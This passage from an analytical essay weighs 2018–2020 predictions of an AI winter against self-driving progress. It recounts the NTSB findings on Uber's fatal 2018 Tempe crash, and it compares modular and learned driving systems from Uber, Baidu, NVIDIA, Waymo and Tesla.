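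The two men also disagreed about remote staff. Piekniewski held that self-driving would be profitable only if the cars were truly autonomous. In January 2020 one of Templeton's readers made the same point, doubting that Waymo could yet match Uber and Lyft on price. The reader calculated that Waymo would need several thousand years to cover the developed parts of the United States if it added 20 square miles a year, the size of its driverless area in Arizona. Templeton replied that the cars needed remote advice only at complicated spots where they had time to wait. He suggested that the cost would be bearable if 0.5 per cent of the cars were in such a spot at any moment. At that rate one employee could in principle look after about 200 cars. He admitted that Waymo had not disclosed how often its cars requested help or how many staff it had per car, so nobody outside the company could check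 his estimate.

### AI was wider than driving

In practice, The Batch treated delays in self-driving cars separately from the state of AI. *Driverless Cars Stall* described 2019 as a year of retrenchment for car makers, some of which had once promised autonomous vehicles by 2017. It also cited a statement by Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, that such vehicles would probably never drive in all conditions. The newsletter had found little sign of a winter that autumn, and its writers evidently saw no contradiction between the two positions.

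Steve Hanson of Rutgers University, who called himself "the optimist" in the AIhub conversation, listed healthcare and military work among the many areas deep learning was moving into. AIhub's *What is AI* (2021) recounts an earlier exchange in which Michael Jordan, a prominent machine-learning researcher, wanted less hype and a human-centred engineering discipline, and Hanson replied in an essay that the revolution had arrived and was "the real thing". But Hanson saw a risk in having so many projects under way, since some would fail by chance and a conspicuous failure would make the others look suspect. He thought that an overhyped product failing dramatically in the market would cause a backlash. Piekniewski proposed a similar mechanism, but Hanson did not expect the backlash to go as far as a winter.

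Henry Kautz, a computer scientist at the University of Rochester, gave an award lecture to the main American AI association in February 2020. In *The Third AI Summer*, Kautz (2020) distinguished three periods of optimism, or "summers", by what each was based on. Researchers in the first believed in general problem solving, and those in the second believed in knowledge engineering, the method behind expert systems. Advances in machine learning had produced the third, and he thought the stakes were now incalculably higher. On this view, the failure of hand-written rules is a poor guide to the fate of a method that learns from examples. A pessimist could answer that both earlier summers had also rested on a new method, and both had ended. The history is a reason to judge machine learning on its own merits as a separate case, as Kautz did, but it cannot show that the third summer will last.

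Piekniewski did not accept that breadth of research was a sign of health. He cared about Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines find it hardest to do what people find easy, such as seeing and moving about. By that standard, most of the famous results addressed the wrong problems. OpenAI had won at the video game Dota 2 under rules that favoured its program, then lost once it lifted most of the restrictions. Rethink Robotics, which Rodney Brooks had founded and which Piekniewski admired, had closed. Successes in games did not reassure him because he thought physical skill was the only problem worth solving, and driving came closest to testing it.

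### A slower phase is not a winter

Oskar van Stryk of the Technical University of Darmstadt reminded the AIhub group that "winter" could mean only a cooling of overheated expectations. Hanson used the word in its usual sense of a fall in funding, and said the warning sign to watch for was a drop in government money. That sign fits past winters better than the boom of 2020, because if The Batch was right that research had come to depend on companies, government budgets could hold steady while company funding collapsed.

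Several longtime observers of the field thought a quiet spell would be harmless. In a thread about Piekniewski's post on the forum Tildes, a practitioner who remembered the end of the last winter wrote that researchers and companies had gone on using its techniques. Only the media attention had disappeared, which can mean that a technology has matured. Another participant disputed that progress had stalled, saying deep learning had not come close to its limits. In January 2020, a reader on the technology news forum Slashdot argued that the media had invented the promise of near-human AI and were now announcing its collapse. Another reader there had noticed investors questioning their returns, the kind of sign Piekniewski was watching for.

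Templeton explained the slowdown in self-driving cars with the "hype cycle", a curve drawn by the research firm Gartner on which enthusiasm for a new technology peaks, falls into a "trough of disillusionment" and then recovers. Gartner had put self-driving cars at the peak in 2015, so by 2018, he wrote in Robohub, the trough "doesn't really even need a reason". But people are just as disappointed by technologies that fail, so a trough is not evidence that a recovery will follow. Templeton's evidence about Waymo supports a recovery much better than the curve does.

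Popular Science had quoted an estimate by Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, that a launch in the early 2020s would require safety drivers' interventions to fall by more than 60 per cent every year. The magazine put the actual rate at 20 per cent in some years and in single digits in others. An improvement that takes three years at 60 per cent takes about twelve at 20 per cent and more than fifty at 5 per cent, so cars could improve every year and still arrive decades late. Templeton accepted that the last stretch was by far the hardest, since going from 99.9 to 99.99999 per cent reliability means cutting failures ten-thousandfold. But he thought developers would improve faster as they went on, which Moore's estimate did not allow for.

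None of this troubled Piekniewski, who expected the hype to last longer than the money. In October 2018 he called the new scepticism in the press a natural next step and expected the bubble to take a while to deflate. He therefore did not count calm as evidence against a winter, and those who expected only a trough did not count gloom as evidence for one. The two sides could have settled the matter only by agreeing on what level of funding, in what year, would count as a winter.

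### Predictions, reassurances and language models

Templeton came closest to making a testable forecast. In the 2019 review, he expected commercial pilot services in a few cities "shortly" and real deployments after a couple of years of pilots. He expected a "land rush" to be in full swing a couple of years after that, once at least three companies were operating in the United States, with each trying to be the first and only provider in the most attractive cities. Counting from 2020, the deployments would come around 2022 and the rush around 2024. All of this depended on developers deciding that their cars were safe enough, and many might take much longer. Still, his sequence of stages and his claim that companies would rarely compete head to head are specific enough to check.

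The replies mainly offered reassurance. The practitioner on Tildes also predicted, without giving dates, that narrow techniques, some of them not deep learning, would transform manufacturing, agriculture and ordinary business processes while the media looked elsewhere. The Batch's "little sign" described 2019 and made no prediction about 2021. Littman's protection against "the worst possible outcomes" could hold even if funding fell severely. Mind Matters said that deep learning systems "will endure" as flexible pattern matchers, but expert systems had also endured after their funding ended.

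Almost no one who replied expected the next advance to come from language. The engineer on the fast.ai forum named speech and vision as the fields with incredible progress, and Hanson singled out healthcare. DeepMind's vice president of research, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told BBC News that the 2020s would bring renewed efforts to build general-purpose AI, but did not say what they would build on. Edward Grefenstette of Facebook's AI laboratory told the same reporter that using more data and computation had produced impressive advances but was not "appropriate or scalable for every problem". He wanted systems that learned more from less data, which is nearly the opposite of how developers then improved language models.

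Geoffrey Hinton was the partial exception. In a November 2020 interview with MIT Technology Review, excerpted in Slashdot's *AI Godfather Geoff Hinton* (2020), he said, "I do believe deep learning is going to be able to do everything." He added that this would take quite a few conceptual breakthroughs like the transformer, a 2017 network design that was very good at representing the meanings of words and that almost all the best language software used by then. OpenAI had already released GPT-3, its largest language model, so Hinton had seen evidence that people writing in 2018 and 2019 had not. Even so, he did not predict that language models themselves would lead the next phase.

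## The Uber crash investigation

People on both sides of the winter argument cited the Arizona death long before anyone knew exactly how it happened. When Piekniewski called it a pin through the AI bubble in May 2018, he had only a preliminary report. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, published the full account in November 2019 as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. Its investigators had the car's data logs, video from inside and outside the car, and the safety driver's phone records.

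At 9:58 p.m. on Sunday 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, 380 feet (116 metres) from the nearest crosswalk. The road was dry and lit by streetlights. A Volvo XC90 was approaching in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph, just under the limit. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car with an experimental self-driving system, which had been in control for 19 minutes. The car had one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and a single safety driver was on board.

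### The last six seconds

The software gave Herzberg a series of labels and predicted her path based on each one. Shortly before the crash, the car slowed slightly because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar, like all later labels) | Stationary | None |
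| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer round her on the right |
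| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alert sounds, gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Safety driver takes the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph and killed her. The safety driver braked 0.7 seconds later.

The NTSB put the gap at first detection at 350 feet, or 107 metres, which is close to the 110 metres a car covers in 5.6 seconds at 44 mph (19.7 metres a second). Stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration. In police tests, the Volvo could brake on that road at about 9 metres per second squared, enough to stop in about 21 metres. Uber capped its software's braking at 7, which gives 28 metres. It also limited how quickly the braking could build up, which lengthens the stop to about 41 metres. Even with both limits, the car could have begun braking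 three seconds after the software first detected Herzberg and still stopped short of her.

The sensors detected the pedestrian in time, but the software mishandled the detection. It predicted an object's path from its previous positions and the usual goal of that type of object. For a vehicle or bicycle in a lane, the goal was to continue along the lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the way.

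Whenever the software changed its label for Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a newly detected object. Without that history, it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. If a label lasted a few tenths of a second, the software used the goal it assumed for that type of object and predicted that she would travel up the next lane, parallel to the car. Her earlier positions would have shown that she was walking steadily across the road. The first plan to avoid her came 1.5 seconds before impact, and it was to pass on the right, the side she was walking towards.

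### Why the car did not brake

When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg, and full braking might just have stopped it in time. Hackaday's *Fatalities vs False Positives* (2018) reached a similar conclusion from the preliminary report's slightly different figures, and added that no human driver could have reacted fast enough from that point. At Uber's braking limit of 7 metres per second squared, however, the car needed nearly 27 metres to stop, so the software could not avoid a collision without exceeding that limit.

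Uber had two rules for this situation. Under the first, called action suppression, the software held back hard braking for one second while it checked that the hazard was real or the safety driver took over. It did not alert the driver when that second began. Under the second, if the permitted braking still could not prevent the crash, the software would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, rather than brake hard to reduce the force of the impact. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

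Uber told the NTSB that it was worried about false alarms, which could make the car brake violently for nothing. Brad Templeton had inferred this from the preliminary report. In *Did Uber really botch the switch to one driver*, a May 2018 post on his blog Brad Ideas, he wrote that a car that regularly brakes hard "for ghosts" is neither safe nor pleasant, and that leaving emergencies to a human is generally acceptable. But he thought Uber should at least have sounded an alert immediately and allowed hard braking when the software was very confident.

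The Volvo also had a factory-fitted emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's self-driving system was in control, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise competing commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk and found that, with its system on, the car would have avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product, and the simulation assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard car either missed the dummy or slowed down a great deal.

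### The causes the NTSB named

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road and the automated system because she was distracted by a television show she was streaming on her phone. She looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, including from six seconds before the crash until one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking.

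It named three contributing failures by Uber, and attributed all of them to a poor safety culture:

- inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks
- ineffective oversight of the safety drivers
- no adequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that seldom fails

Uber had no safety division, and its head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no safety experience. Each test car carried two people until autumn 2017, when Uber gave one person both jobs, which let it run more cars. Uber had cameras pointed at its drivers but rarely checked the footage, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed footage of this driver before the crash. The NTSB also listed as contributing factors Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

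Some critics objected to this ranking. Marc Green, on his website Visual Expert, found it surprising that the NTSB had blamed the driver after agreeing that people are bad at monitoring automation. Templeton defended the ranking in Brad Ideas' *NTSB holds hearing on Uber Fatality*. He argued that every company's test cars have flaws that would cause a crash if the safety driver were negligent, so blaming the flaws would amount to blaming road testing itself. The NTSB does not assign legal liability. By then prosecutors had cleared Uber of criminal liability, according to Techdirt's *Report Suggests Rampant Negligence In Uber Self Driving Car Fatality* (2019). The Batch reported in *Blind Spot* that Herzberg's family had sued the company and settled.

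Green's objection is strong because Uber had chosen to make one person the last safeguard. But on either view the main causes were human and organisational, and neither establishes that neural networks cannot learn to drive.

### Learned and hand-written parts

The software also failed, and part of that failure may well have been in a learned component. For more than five seconds it kept changing its classification of Herzberg and never labelled her a pedestrian. Developers used neural networks for this kind of object recognition, and a person pushing a bicycle is easy to misclassify. However, the NTSB reported the classifier's outputs without explaining how Uber built it. Templeton also noticed that the NTSB reported almost nothing about how the camera software classified her. All the labels in the table came from radar or lidar, so they are poor evidence about image recognition, the part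 of deep learning that Piekniewski thought had stalled.

The other faults seem to be rules that engineers chose. The software discarded an object's history when its label changed, treated unknown objects as stationary, suppressed hard braking for a second, and did not brake to soften a crash. Changing these rules did not require advances in machine learning. Templeton considered the lost history a worse error than the wrong labels, because developers expect classification mistakes and rely on tracking to compensate for them.

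Another rule concerned pedestrians outside crosswalks, to whom the software did not assign the goal of crossing the road. The rule drew heavy press coverage, including a Techdirt article quoting a news report that Uber had not programmed the car "to recognize and react to jaywalkers". Templeton, who had made a similar claim, published a correction after the NTSB's hearing. He concluded that the rule had played no part, because it applied only to objects labelled as pedestrians and the software never gave Herzberg that label. The NTSB still listed it among the reasons the software failed to predict her path. Templeton's account of that night is consistent with the log, but the rule was still a defect. Even a correct label might not have saved Herzberg, because the software could predict a crossing outside a crosswalk only from her observed movement, and only while the pedestrian label stayed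 the same.

Jaywalking was common, and Uber's designers had not accounted for it even though they knew about it. The company trained its safety drivers to expect jaywalkers, and the drivers told investigators that they met them routinely. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. The city counted 66 people walking along that stretch of road on one day in June 2018, although a concert nearby probably raised the number.

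The faults are not completely separate, though. Uber suppressed braking because it was worried about false alarms, and reliable perception would have produced fewer of them. A pessimist could fairly say that the hand-written rule compensated for a weak perception system. In *Uber Self-Driving Crash*, jefftk wrote that with a company he trusted more, he would have suspected that the system failed to identify a person pushing a bike and was not cautious enough about unknown input. With Uber, he suspected it was simply pushing out immature technology.

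### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all road testing the day after the crash, and on 26 March Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test there. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters, at no more than 25 mph. By then the software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk. Uber had removed action suppression and let the car brake hard even when that could only make a crash less severe. It had also changed the frequency of its radars so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. Two people rode in each car again, and a camera system sounded a chime if the person at the wheel looked away from the road for several seconds.

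Uber replayed the crash in simulation using its software from September 2018. The new version labelled Herzberg a pedestrian from 88 metres away, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber ran this test itself, on a case its engineers already knew. Both the labels and the rules had improved, so the test cannot show which change mattered most. Uber also reported that false alarms had not increased without action suppression, but this was at 25 mph, when a car can stop in about seven metres and has less need to brake hard for something uncertain. Uber told the NTSB that it expected its new safety management system to be fully in place by 2024, but it sold the self-driving unit before then.

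### Piekniewski's reading of the preliminary report

The preliminary report already stated that the software had changed its label for Herzberg several times and that Uber did not let it make emergency stops. Piekniewski focused on the label changes. In the text VentureBeat reprinted, he mentioned the "general system design failure" only in a clause. Four days before his post, Streetsblog USA had emphasized the braking in its headline, *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018).

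He was right that the labels mattered too much. A system that kept tracking a solid object moving towards its lane, whatever it was, would have had time to stop. But he described the software as still deciding when it should have acted, and the final report does not support that. The software acted on each label as it came instead of waiting for a settled one, and until 1.5 seconds before impact each label led it to predict that Herzberg would stay out of the way. Volvo's system also classifies what it detects, and it braked in time in most of the simulations, so classification was not in itself the problem.

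Piekniewski could not have known about the discarded positions, which became public later. Templeton, working from the same preliminary report, had speculated that the software might not have recognized the unknown object, the car and the bicycle as the same object, and the final report showed that he was close. The evidence available in May 2018 was thus enough to suggest an engineering fault specific to Uber, but Piekniewski used it to support a claim about deep learning in general.

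### How much one crash can prove

A single well-documented crash can prove that a company put a car with a particular fault on a public road, and it can identify problems that other developers should look for. After the Uber crash, the NTSB urged federal regulators to require and evaluate safety reports from every company testing self-driving cars. Only 16 companies had filed one voluntarily, while 62 had permits to test in California.

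The crash is weak evidence of how often self-driving cars fail. If a fleet has had one fatal crash, the standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the expected number over the same distance runs from about 0.025 to 5.6, so the true rate could be forty times lower than the observed one or more than five times higher. Uber's earlier record would have given little warning. Between September 2016 and the fatal crash, its cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car.

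Uber's crash also does not represent other companies' results. In the comments under his May 2018 post, Templeton said that Waymo's cars had been at fault in one minor incident in close to six million miles, also with safety drivers for most of that distance. Both companies used the same kinds of sensors on public roads in the same state, so a limit on deep learning that applied to both would not easily explain the difference between them.

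## How much of a 2018 self-driving car was deep learning

The faults in Uber's car lay partly in a classifier, which was probably a trained network, and partly in rules that engineers had chosen. Most self-driving cars of the period similarly combined trained networks with rules chosen by engineers. *A Survey of Autonomous Driving* (Yurtsever, Lambert and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual design as a chain of modules that engineers could build and test separately. Deep learning had become the dominant method for many of the modules' tasks, but not all.

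The survey team's own car at Nagoya University was a Toyota Prius with one rotating lidar and four cameras. Neural networks detected objects in the camera images and the lidar data. A matching program found the car's position on a stored map, a statistical filter tracked pedestrians and cyclists, and a search program chose the path. The car used deep learning only for perception, apart from an experimental network that rated how risky a scene looked. Commercial fleets were more elaborate, but papers from Uber, Baidu and Waymo suggest that they divided the work similarly around 2018, with learned methods beginning to spread into the later stages.

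| Task | Usual method around 2018 | Learned alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the car's position | Matching lidar scans to a stored map | Little used |
| Detecting objects | Deep networks | Already standard |
| Tracking objects | Simple matching rules and statistical filters | Networks that score possible matches |
| Prediction | Formulas for motion, lane maps | Networks that read an overhead picture of the scene |
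| Planning | Search and optimisation with costs set by engineers | Networks that copy human drivers or learn the costs |

### Maps, detection and tracking

Satellite positioning is too inaccurate for city driving, and it fails in tunnels and among tall buildings. Most advanced systems therefore located the car by matching the latest lidar scan to a three-dimensional map made beforehand, shifting and rotating the scan until it fitted. Yurtsever and colleagues cite a system of this kind with a typical error below 10 centimetres. Such a system needed no neural network, but people had to drive the streets, build the map and mark the lanes on it. Roadworks and growing vegetation put the map out of date. Some researchers argued that the road network was too large and changed too quickly for this method to work everywhere, so mapping alone could slow a company's expansion.

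Deep learning had transformed object detection. After the ImageNet result of 2012, researchers working on camera images switched almost entirely to neural networks, and lidar followed a few years later. Older lidar programs removed the ground from the cloud of points and grouped the remaining points that lay close together, whereas the newer networks learned to recognise cars from the points themselves. On KITTI, a widely used collection of labelled driving scenes, the best lidar network in the survey scored about 76 per cent for cars of medium difficulty, on a measure that combines the share of real cars a program finds with the share of its detections that are correct. Networks also had to be fast, so developers often chose a faster one over a more accurate one.

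Tracking was still mostly conventional. The software linked each new detection to the nearest earlier one and used a statistical filter to smooth out measurement errors. Uber researchers Frossard and Urtasun combined this approach with deep learning in *End-to-end Learning of Multi-sensor 3D Tracking by Detection* (2018). They trained networks to detect objects and to score how likely two detections were to be of the same object, then used an ordinary optimisation program to find the best overall set of matches.

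### Prediction

In 2018, most companies did not yet use deep learning to predict how other road users would move. Five months after the Arizona crash, Djuric, Radosavljevic and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Uncertainty-aware Short-term Motion Prediction of Traffic Actors for Autonomous Driving* that most deployed systems used well-established engineered methods. Honda's system estimated a vehicle's position, speed and heading with a Kalman filter, a standard statistical tool, and assumed that the motion would continue, regardless of the road. Mercedes-Benz's system assigned the vehicle to a lane on the map and generated paths along it, a method that fails when somebody does not follow a lane. Uber's car in the Arizona crash also relied on lanes when it predicted that Herzberg would travel up the next one.

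Djuric and colleagues, who worked for Uber, drew an overhead picture of the 30 metres around each vehicle, showing lanes, crosswalks and other traffic, with earlier positions as fading boxes. An image-processing network used this picture and the vehicle's speed, acceleration and rate of turning to predict its positions over the next three seconds. The researchers trained it on 240 hours of human driving in Pittsburgh and Phoenix. The average error was 1.46 metres for the Kalman filter, 1.09 metres for lane-following and 0.62 metres for the best network. The comparison favoured lane-following, because where several lanes were possible they counted only its most accurate prediction.

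The researchers trained the network only on vehicles, and only on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less. It predicted a single path for each vehicle, so its errors grew quickly beyond three seconds, by which time a driver at a junction might have gone any of three ways. Uber tried it on its cars and called the tests successful, but published no figures from them.

Uber researchers presented another network in 2018, and posted the paper online later, that merged detection with prediction. Casas, Luo and Urtasun explain in *IntentNet* (2021) that separate modules lose information, because a detector passes on only a box for each vehicle and the predictor never receives the rest of the sensor data. Their network took one second of lidar data and a map drawn in 17 layers. In a single pass it located each vehicle, gave probabilities for eight intentions, such as turning left or staying parked,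 and forecast three seconds of movement. It scored 75.4 per cent on a fairly strict test of detection, against 68.1 for the earlier Uber network that inspired it. But people had prepared the map, and a written rule filled in traffic lights that the cameras couldn't see. If a protected turn had a green light, for example, the software marked a straight lane that crossed it as red.

### Planning

Baidu, the Chinese search company, published the code of its self-driving platform, Apollo, so its planner is unusually well documented. The version that Fan, Zhu and colleagues describe in *Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner* (2018) relied on search and optimisation, with no trained network. For each lane the car might use, it worked as follows:

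1. It scattered rows of points over at least the next 200 metres or eight seconds of road and joined them with smooth curves.
2. It gave each curve a cost, which was the sum of a penalty for sharp changes of direction, a penalty for straying from the lane's centre and a penalty for coming close to obstacles. The last was zero at a comfortable distance, rose as the gap shrank and became enormous inside a safety buffer.
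3. It searched for the cheapest chain of curves, which also settled whether to pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and then smoothed the result.
4. It chose a speed for each moment along the path in the same two steps, a rough search followed by smoothing.

The planner then compared the lanes. It treated traffic law as a fixed limit but could adjust its decisions to yield, overtake or edge round something. In one of Baidu's examples, the car and an oncoming vehicle are each travelling at 10 metres a second. The planner first plans to move over where they would meet, 40 metres ahead, and to slow to 5 metres a second. Slowing down shifts the meeting point to 30 metres ahead, so the planner plans the move again for that point and speeds up afterwards. The whole calculation took less than a tenth of a second on average.

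Hand-written planners also had edge cases, so the pessimists' complaint about neural networks applied to the code around them too. Baidu's earlier planner had relied on many more rules about how to treat each obstacle, and the company's daily road tests kept exposing situations in which it failed. Fan and colleagues wrote that planners of this type get trapped in edge cases. With several obstacles in the road, there might be no path that satisfied every decision the rules had already made.

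Learned planners existed, mainly in research. *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2021) describes another Uber design, first presented in 2019. Its network used lidar data and a map to score every place the car could occupy. Ordinary software then drew up many physically possible paths and picked the one with the best score. In effect, training replaced scoring formulas like those Baidu's engineers had written. The planner beat every rival method in tests on data from several North American cities. But Yurtsever and colleagues judged that learned planners were not yet widely used in real systems, because they generalised poorly, needed labelled data and had no hard-coded safety measures.

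### NVIDIA's steering network

The end-to-end driving that Piekniewski dismissed in May 2018 skipped this chain of modules. His main example was NVIDIA's. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes NVIDIA's best-known experiment, in which a network took the image from one forward-facing camera and output 1/r, where r is the radius in metres of the turn the car should make. This number is zero on a straight road, negative for a left turn and positive for a right turn, so a right-hand bend with a radius of 50 metres gives 0.02. The network had nine layers and about 250,000 weights, compared with some 60 million weights in the network that won ImageNet in 2012.

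NVIDIA had collected about 72 hours of driving data by the end of March 2016, mostly in New Jersey, by day and night and in rain, fog and snow. The engineers trained the network only on stretches in which the driver stayed in a lane, adjusting its weights to reduce the squared difference between its output and the driver's action.

Good drivers rarely drift towards the kerb, so their recordings contain few examples of how to recover. NVIDIA created these examples by adding two cameras, one on each side of the windscreen, which recorded roughly what the central camera would have seen if the car were out of position. Software generated images for further shifts and rotations. The engineers paired each altered image with a steering value that would bring the car back into position within two seconds.

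On a typical drive from NVIDIA's office in Holmdel to Atlantic Highlands, the network steered for about 98 per cent of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road into another. It also covered ten miles of a divided highway with no human intervention. In its simulations, NVIDIA assumed that each intervention would last six seconds. If that held on the road, the driver took over about once every five minutes. The network also had no control over speed, so it couldn't brake.

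This was an impressive result for 72 hours of data. Nobody had labelled the edges of the road, yet the network's first layers responded to them. But it showed only that a small network could follow a lane, which is much easier than driving a taxi. NVIDIA's team had also already considered the objection Piekniewski later raised, that a steering angle carries too little information to learn from. According to *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), an account of the project, the team's opening questions included whether human steering paired with video was a sufficient training signal and whether the approach could scale to production.

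### ChauffeurNet

Waymo's *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) tested how far imitating human drivers could go with much more data. Krizhevsky had led the 2012 ImageNet entry. The network received a simple overhead drawing instead of camera images. Waymo's existing perception software made this drawing from the sensor data, with boxes for vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, the state of the traffic lights, the speed limits and the intended route. The network produced ten points for the car to pass through over the next two seconds, and a separate controller converted them into steering and braking. It trained on 26 to 30 million examples, about 60 days of continuous driving by skilled drivers.

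Plain copying still failed, for two reasons. First, a small error puts the car in a position where the recorded drivers had rarely been, so the network's next output is worse and the errors build up. Second, the input included the car's own recent path. In the recordings, a car that is about to stop at a stop sign is already slowing down, so a network can match the data by continuing whatever the car has been doing. When that network drives by itself, nothing starts the slowing, and the car never stops. Bansal and colleagues dealt with this second problem by hiding the past path in half of the training examples.

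To deal with the drift, the researchers altered recorded journeys. They moved a point in the middle of a path by up to half a metre and turned the car by up to 60 degrees, then fitted a smooth route back to the original end point. Some of these routes ran into other vehicles or off the road, which the real drivers had never done. The researchers also added penalties to the training. One penalised overlap between the car's predicted position and any other object, another penalised leaving the road, and a third kept the car to the shape of the intended path. In the final version, they switched off the reward for copying in a random half of the examples, so that only the penalties counted there.

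They tested five versions in simulation, with 20 variations of each situation.

| Version | Passing a parked car | Returning to the lane after being put off course |
|---|---|---|
| Copying only | Collided in about half, sometimes got stuck | Never recovered |
| With altered journeys | Collided in about half | Recovered in half, at lower speeds |
| With altered journeys and extra losses | Collided in about half | Recovered in half, at lower speeds |
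| The same, with copying given half the weight | Collided in about half | Always recovered |
| The same, with copying switched off at random | Collided in 10 per cent | Always recovered |

Some of the parked-car tests began at such high speed that perhaps nobody could have got past safely, so the 10 per cent figure is useful only for comparison. The final version was also worse than the fourth at following a slow car, and in two extreme cases it clipped the edge of the road while trying to get round it. On recorded data, the network trained only to copy human drivers matched their paths more closely than the final version did, although it drove far worse.

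On a real car, the final version replaced Waymo's planner, while the perception software, map, route-finder and controller stayed the same. The car handled stop signs and turns and drove for long periods without straying from its path. Waymo offered videos as evidence but gave no mileage or count of takeovers. Bansal and colleagues wrote that the network was "not yet fully competitive" with conventional motion planning. It could not do U-turns and was sometimes too aggressive in rare situations. Their experiment supports Piekniewski's view that copying alone was too poor a signal. It also weakens his conclusion, because the researchers got most of the improvement from better training data and losses, without abandoning deep learning.

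### Tesla's Software 2.0

Andrej Karpathy, who joined Tesla in June 2017, argued for a much larger role for neural networks. His essay that November, *Software 2.0*, described training programs instead of writing them. The engineer chooses the network's design and collects examples of the desired behaviour. Karpathy thought that for many practical problems, collecting examples is much easier than writing the program. He acknowledged that such software would be hard to understand and could fail in strange ways.

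In talks over the next two years, Karpathy described networks taking over jobs from the hand-written code in Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. One was noticing when a car in the next lane is about to cut in. Tesla trained a network to do this on recordings of cut-ins from its customers' cars, rather than having engineers write rules about indicators and sideways movement. The recordings needed little labelling by hand, because the later part of each one shows whether the other car moved across. Tesla also didn't use the lidar and detailed maps that robotaxi companies used, so its networks had to work out from camera images much of what Waymo could measure or look up. Autopilot's planning still depended heavily on hand-written code, most of which Tesla replaced only after 2020.

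Waymo used learned parts where they worked best and conventional ones elsewhere. Bansal and colleagues gave practical reasons for using a drawing of the scene as their network's input. The network needed fewer examples, and engineers could mix real and simulated data and test it thoroughly in simulation before driving it on a road. They could also combine a trained planner with hand-written modules and keep its proposals within hard limits, such as the legal speed.

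Waymo and Tesla both missed their target dates. By 2019 Waymo had some cars running with nobody at the wheel, while every Tesla needed an attentive driver. Waymo relied less on neural networks and was closer to a robotaxi, which gives the pessimists some support. But it also had lidar, a head start of several years and a small, well-mapped area to work in, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the networks.

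### What a late car was evidence of

A driverless car's reliability depends on all its parts, so a missed deadline alone is not enough to tell which parts held it back. Suppose that perception, prediction, planning and mapping each cause one serious failure in 1,000 hours of driving. The car then fails once in 250 hours. If better networks halve the failures in perception, the car still fails once in 286 hours, so deep learning could be advancing quickly while the launch date hardly moves. If perception instead causes nine in ten failures, the same advance nearly doubles the time between failures.

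Some of the delay had little to do with software design. Yurtsever and colleagues noted that neither the industry nor regulators had an established procedure for certifying that a car was safe. Baidu's planner had driven about 68,000 kilometres (42,000 miles) on real roads by May 2018. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, which is more than 2,000 times that distance, so a company could not use such a record to show that its cars were as safe as human drivers. Lidar, map-making and safety drivers also cost money, however good the neural networks were.

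The best objection to this reasoning is that the learned parts mattered most. The survey cites the fatal Tesla crash in which Autopilot mistook a white trailer for the sky, a perception error that no later stage corrected. It also reports that shadows, bad weather and changing seasons can make trained detectors fail, and calls poor or changing light a central obstacle to widespread use. Rare behaviour is a problem for learned prediction too. Uber's data for IntentNet contained about 29 million examples of parked vehicles but 224,000 of vehicles changing lanes to the right, or 0.4 per cent of all examples. *Predicting Motion of Vulnerable Road Users using High-Definition Maps and Efficient ConvNets* (2019) describes pedestrians and cyclists, the people a car most needs to avoid, as less predictable than other traffic.

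Engineers also kept many hand-written rules because they did not trust neural networks on their own. The large share of conventional code may therefore partly reflect deep learning's weaknesses, and a pessimist could count it as evidence for a winter.

This objection is strong for perception, where deep learning was standard and did fail. It is weaker for prediction, where most deployed systems still used formulas in 2018 and Uber's network had less than half the Kalman filter's error. When a Google car hit a bus in 2016, its software had assumed that the bus driver would yield, but nothing in the survey suggests that a neural network made that assumption. The papers support the claim that the networks of 2018 were not reliable enough to replace a driver's vision without lidar, maps and rules, but not the claim that deep learning had stopped improving. In each stage where researchers compared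 a newer network with an older method, the newer network usually performed better.

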